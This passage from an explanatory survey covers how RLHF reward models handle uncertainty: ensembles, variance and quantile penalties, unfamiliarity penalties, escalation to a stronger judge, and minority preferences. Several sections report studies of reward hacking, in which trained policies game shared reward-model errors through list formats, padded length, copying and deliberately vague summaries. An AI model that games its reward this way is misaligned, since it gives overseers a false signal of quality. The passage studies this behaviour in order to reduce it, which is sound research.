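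This approach is a form of distributionally robust optimization, a term that also covers protection against changes in the prompts. For example, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) gives more weight to training examples on which the model does badly. This weighting may help with unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't represent uncertainty about the reward of a particular response.

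### Why a variance penalty needs a fixed scale

Suppose β = 1 and two responses have normal reward distributions. Response C has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and response D has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Under the robust rule, C scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and D scores 1.8 − 0.02 = 1.78, so D ranks higher.

Dividing every mean and standard deviation by ten reverses the ranking. C now scores 0.2 − 0.005 = 0.195, and D scores 0.18 − 0.0002 = 0.1798. A Gaussian reward model still predicts the same preferences, because comparisons don't determine its scale, so two equally good fits to the same votes can rank the responses in opposite orders.

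The reversal happens because the means shrink by a factor of ten and the variances by a factor of 100. A penalty on the standard deviation keeps the order the same. Subtracting half the standard deviation gives C 1.5 and D 1.7 before the change, and 0.15 and 0.17 after it. Ranking responses by a low quantile or by their lowest score also gives the same order before and after.

A variance penalty needs rewards on a fixed scale. If the rewards were multiplied by ten, the penalty's weight β would have to be divided by ten to keep the same ranking, and a developer would only make that change if they knew the scale had changed. Bradley-Terry ensembles already have a fixed scale. For a Gaussian model, the developer can add threshold labels, as Fang and colleagues do, or divide all the scores by their standard deviation on a reference set of responses.

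### The 2023 ensemble experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a variance penalty as ways to combine scores from several reward models. A reward model with seven billion parameters replaced human judges. It labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, changing only the random seed. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The large model then scored the responses that the small models had selected, so the researchers could see when higher scores from the small models no longer meant better responses.

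In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, selecting responses by the lowest score or with the variance penalty showed no over-optimization. Selecting by the mean led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. All three rules still did much better than a typical single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization, but eliminated it only with a small drift penalty (β = 0.01). With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a β of 0.2, which noticeably worsened the final policy. When the labels were noisy, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The variance penalty thus kept the policy close to responses on which the models agreed.

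This setup favors ensembles. The label errors were random, and the same model supplied the labels and judged the results. If that model had a bias, such as scoring long answers higher, all five small models would have learned it, and the experiment couldn't have revealed it because the results were judged with the same bias.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained on real human preferences and got less encouraging results. They also used ensembles of five, whose members were pretrained either separately or in a single shared run. When the ensembles were used to pick the best of several summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one 90% of the time with separate pretraining and 87.3% with shared pretraining. Single reward models averaged 85.3%. The rules for combining scores differed little in performance. Taking the mean was usually best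 or close to it, and taking the lowest score did worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with smaller models on the summaries.

During reinforcement learning, some policies' scores from the larger reward model fell even as their training reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles of separately pretrained ones. Evaluation by a language model that hadn't seen the preference data showed more over-optimization than evaluation by the larger reward model, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same labels as the training reward models makes some of the same errors.

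The ensemble members also all mistakenly rewarded certain habits. About 8% of the helpfulness responses in the human data were in list format, compared with roughly 50% after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions, but that their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

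### What disagreement cannot detect

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge adds a point for a bulleted list. The scores would be the same if lists really made answers one point better, so a developer can't tell which is true by any calculation on the scores. To find out, the developer needs outside evidence, such as new human votes or problems with known answers.

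Disagreement between judges measures the errors that differ between them, which averaging already reduces. Shared errors remain in the average, and choosing among more responses makes them more harmful. If the errors in the average score are roughly normal with variance v, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated on average by at most √(2v · log K), apart from any constant offset for the prompt. With a variance of 0.25, this limit is 1.2 points for 16 responses and 1.8 points for 512.

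The paper also compares scoring rules on 120 grade-school math problems, with five judges choosing among 32 responses from a small language model. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer on 12 problems, compared with 13 for both the lowest score and the uncertainty penalty, and 9 for the best single judge. The test is too small to rule out a useful difference between the rules, especially since only 3% of the model's answers were correct. The result is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that having several judges matters more than how one combines their scores.

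### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Measuring how unfamiliar a response is can sometimes catch errors that all members of an ensemble would make. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the internal numbers of a reward model on typical responses. The network should do this badly on unusual responses, so they use its error as a measure of uncertainty. They rescale rewards and errors to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then subtract a multiple of the error from the reward.

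They trained the network on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and also tested it on two harder benchmarks. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct when a three-billion-parameter language model generated 512 responses per problem.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Most familiar response | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
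| Reward minus unfamiliarity penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline that comes from choosing among too many responses. When responses were chosen by reward alone, GSM8K accuracy had peaked at 79.3% with fewer responses. But ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. The penalty therefore succeeded largely because the reward model was so poor on these problems.

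Penalizing unfamiliar answers may also work partly by favoring answers in the required format. In an example from the paper, the penalty leads to the selection of a short, correct answer with the required final line over a long, wrong one without it. The penalty could also count against correct answers that are unusual. Yu and colleagues did not test tasks where people's preferences define quality, and on those tasks the penalty may favor dull answers because they are typical.

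Another approach reduces the influence of uncertain rewards on training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. In the paper's example, a helpful short answer gets a reward of 8 and a repetitive long one gets 20. The group average is 9, so training discourages the helpful answer and strongly encourages the repetitive one.

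Their reward model predicts quantiles, and the width of the range between them gives a noise variance for each response. They multiply the response's influence by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance),

where the signal variance estimates how much the group's true rewards differ. If the signal variance is 4 and a response's noise variance is 36, its influence falls to a tenth. This works in both directions. An uncertain response with a low reward also has less influence, so training discourages it less, whereas a penalty would discourage it more.

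Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments only test how well it predicts ratings. On the less uncertain half of HelpSteer's test responses, the model explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best alternatives. They leave broader tests of policy training to future work. Their formula also makes the noise variance four times too large under their assumption of normal errors, because it uses the full width of the range instead of half. Sun and colleagues' overlap penalty has more direct support, because it delayed over-optimization in actual training.

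### Caution and minority preferences

Hahami and colleagues say that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks uncertainty from limited data. But the same formulas can also be applied to a distribution that describes differences between people, and some methods deliberately combine the two. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reduces the weight of a reward when ensemble members or annotators disagree, on the assumption that both kinds of disagreement make a faulty reward more likely. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated tasks, but its three annotators were artificial, so the experiments didn't test what happens when people disagree because they need different things.

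The objection is that such a rule suppresses what a minority values, even if the distribution is exactly right. The table compares the Pell Grant information with advice on a drug dose that helps most people but is dangerous for one in ten. It also includes a neutral reply and uses the robust rule with β = 1.

| Response | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Exact robust reward | 0.05 quantile |
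|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information: 10 for 20% of people, −1 for the rest | 1.2 | −8.5 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Dose advice: 3 for 90% of people, −10 for the rest | 1.7 | −5.9 | −7.7 | −10 |
| Neutral reply: 0 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean ranks both informative responses above the neutral reply, but all three cautious rules rank them below it. The variance penalty also ranks the grant information below the dangerous advice, because it penalizes a large gain for a minority as heavily as a large loss. The exact robust reward and the low quantile sensibly reverse that order, but they still rank the neutral reply above information that would greatly help a fifth of users and be a minor nuisance to the rest.

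The dose example also gives a good reason for caution, since the cautious rules protect a small group from a serious harm that doesn't show up in the mean. The jailbreak results of Siththaranjan and colleagues support caution too.

Limiting serious losses makes more sense than penalizing all disagreement. A developer could first discard every response whose 0.05 quantile is below −5, then choose the one with the highest mean from the rest. This would block the dose advice and keep the grant information. The limit requires values on a fixed scale, and someone has to decide how much harm is too much. It would also miss a danger that affects only one person in a hundred, and any harm to people other than the user that the judges didn't consider.

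### Filtering, asking and personalizing

Besides changing the scoring rule, developers can respond to uncertainty by filtering careless labels out of the training data. This adds little work because it happens once, before training. However, a filter based on disagreement with the majority may also remove consistent minority views, which no scoring rule can recover later. Asking judges the same question more than once can help distinguish careless judges from those with unusual tastes.

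Seeking a more knowledgeable opinion makes more sense when the reward model lacks data than when people disagree, because another opinion is less likely to settle a disagreement. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests this using DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict, instead of a person. A smaller model reads two responses together and predicts which is better. It also calculates an uncertainty that grows with the pair's distance from the training data, separately from how close the predicted preference is. Only pairs with high uncertainty go to DeepSeek-R1.

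On RewardBench, the small model alone was 87.3% accurate and DeepSeek-R1 alone was 92.3%. Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 88.2% for the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Sending 9% by uncertainty did as well as sending 42% at random. Xu and colleagues did not compare uncertainty-based selection with the simpler rule of sending the pairs with the smallest predicted preference.

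The benefit for policies was smaller. After reinforcement learning, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when uncertainty determined which 18% of pairs went to the judge, and 28.5% when a similar number were chosen at random. The researchers also suggest sending uncertain cases to human annotators, but did not test this. People would be far slower than DeepSeek-R1, so this would work better for collecting labels between training runs than for scoring responses during them. A single annotator's judgment of the zoo essays would also mostly reflect that person's opinion of zoos.

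When users persistently disagree, the natural remedy is to give them different answers. Suppose half of users want a long answer and half want a short one, and each answer is worth 1 to those who want it and 0 to the others. A medium-length answer is worth 0.6 to everyone. If all users must get the same answer, the medium one has the highest mean value, 0.6 compared with 0.5 for the others, and caution strengthens the case for it. A chatbot can improve on this by tailoring the length to each user if it guesses their preferences correctly more than 60% of the time, and it can do better still by asking.

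Personalizing responses requires information about the user, such as earlier choices or an answer to a question. It works well for length and tone, where a wrong guess does little harm. It is a poor way to settle disagreements about safety, because a user who wants dangerous instructions may be the only person who benefits from them. Hong and colleagues' adaptable reward model, which could learn harmful preferences from examples, shows why developers need limits that personalization can't change.

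### Use by leading laboratories

Leading laboratories are interested in reward models that express uncertainty, but their research doesn't establish whether they use distributional reward models to train the chatbots they release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets a goal of giving AI judges well-calibrated uncertainty, so that a judge that is cheap to run can request further guidance when needed. It notes that general-purpose language models don't reliably report their own uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trained a policy with an ensemble, but only in a research experiment, and they used the uncertainty to choose comparisons rather than to penalize responses.
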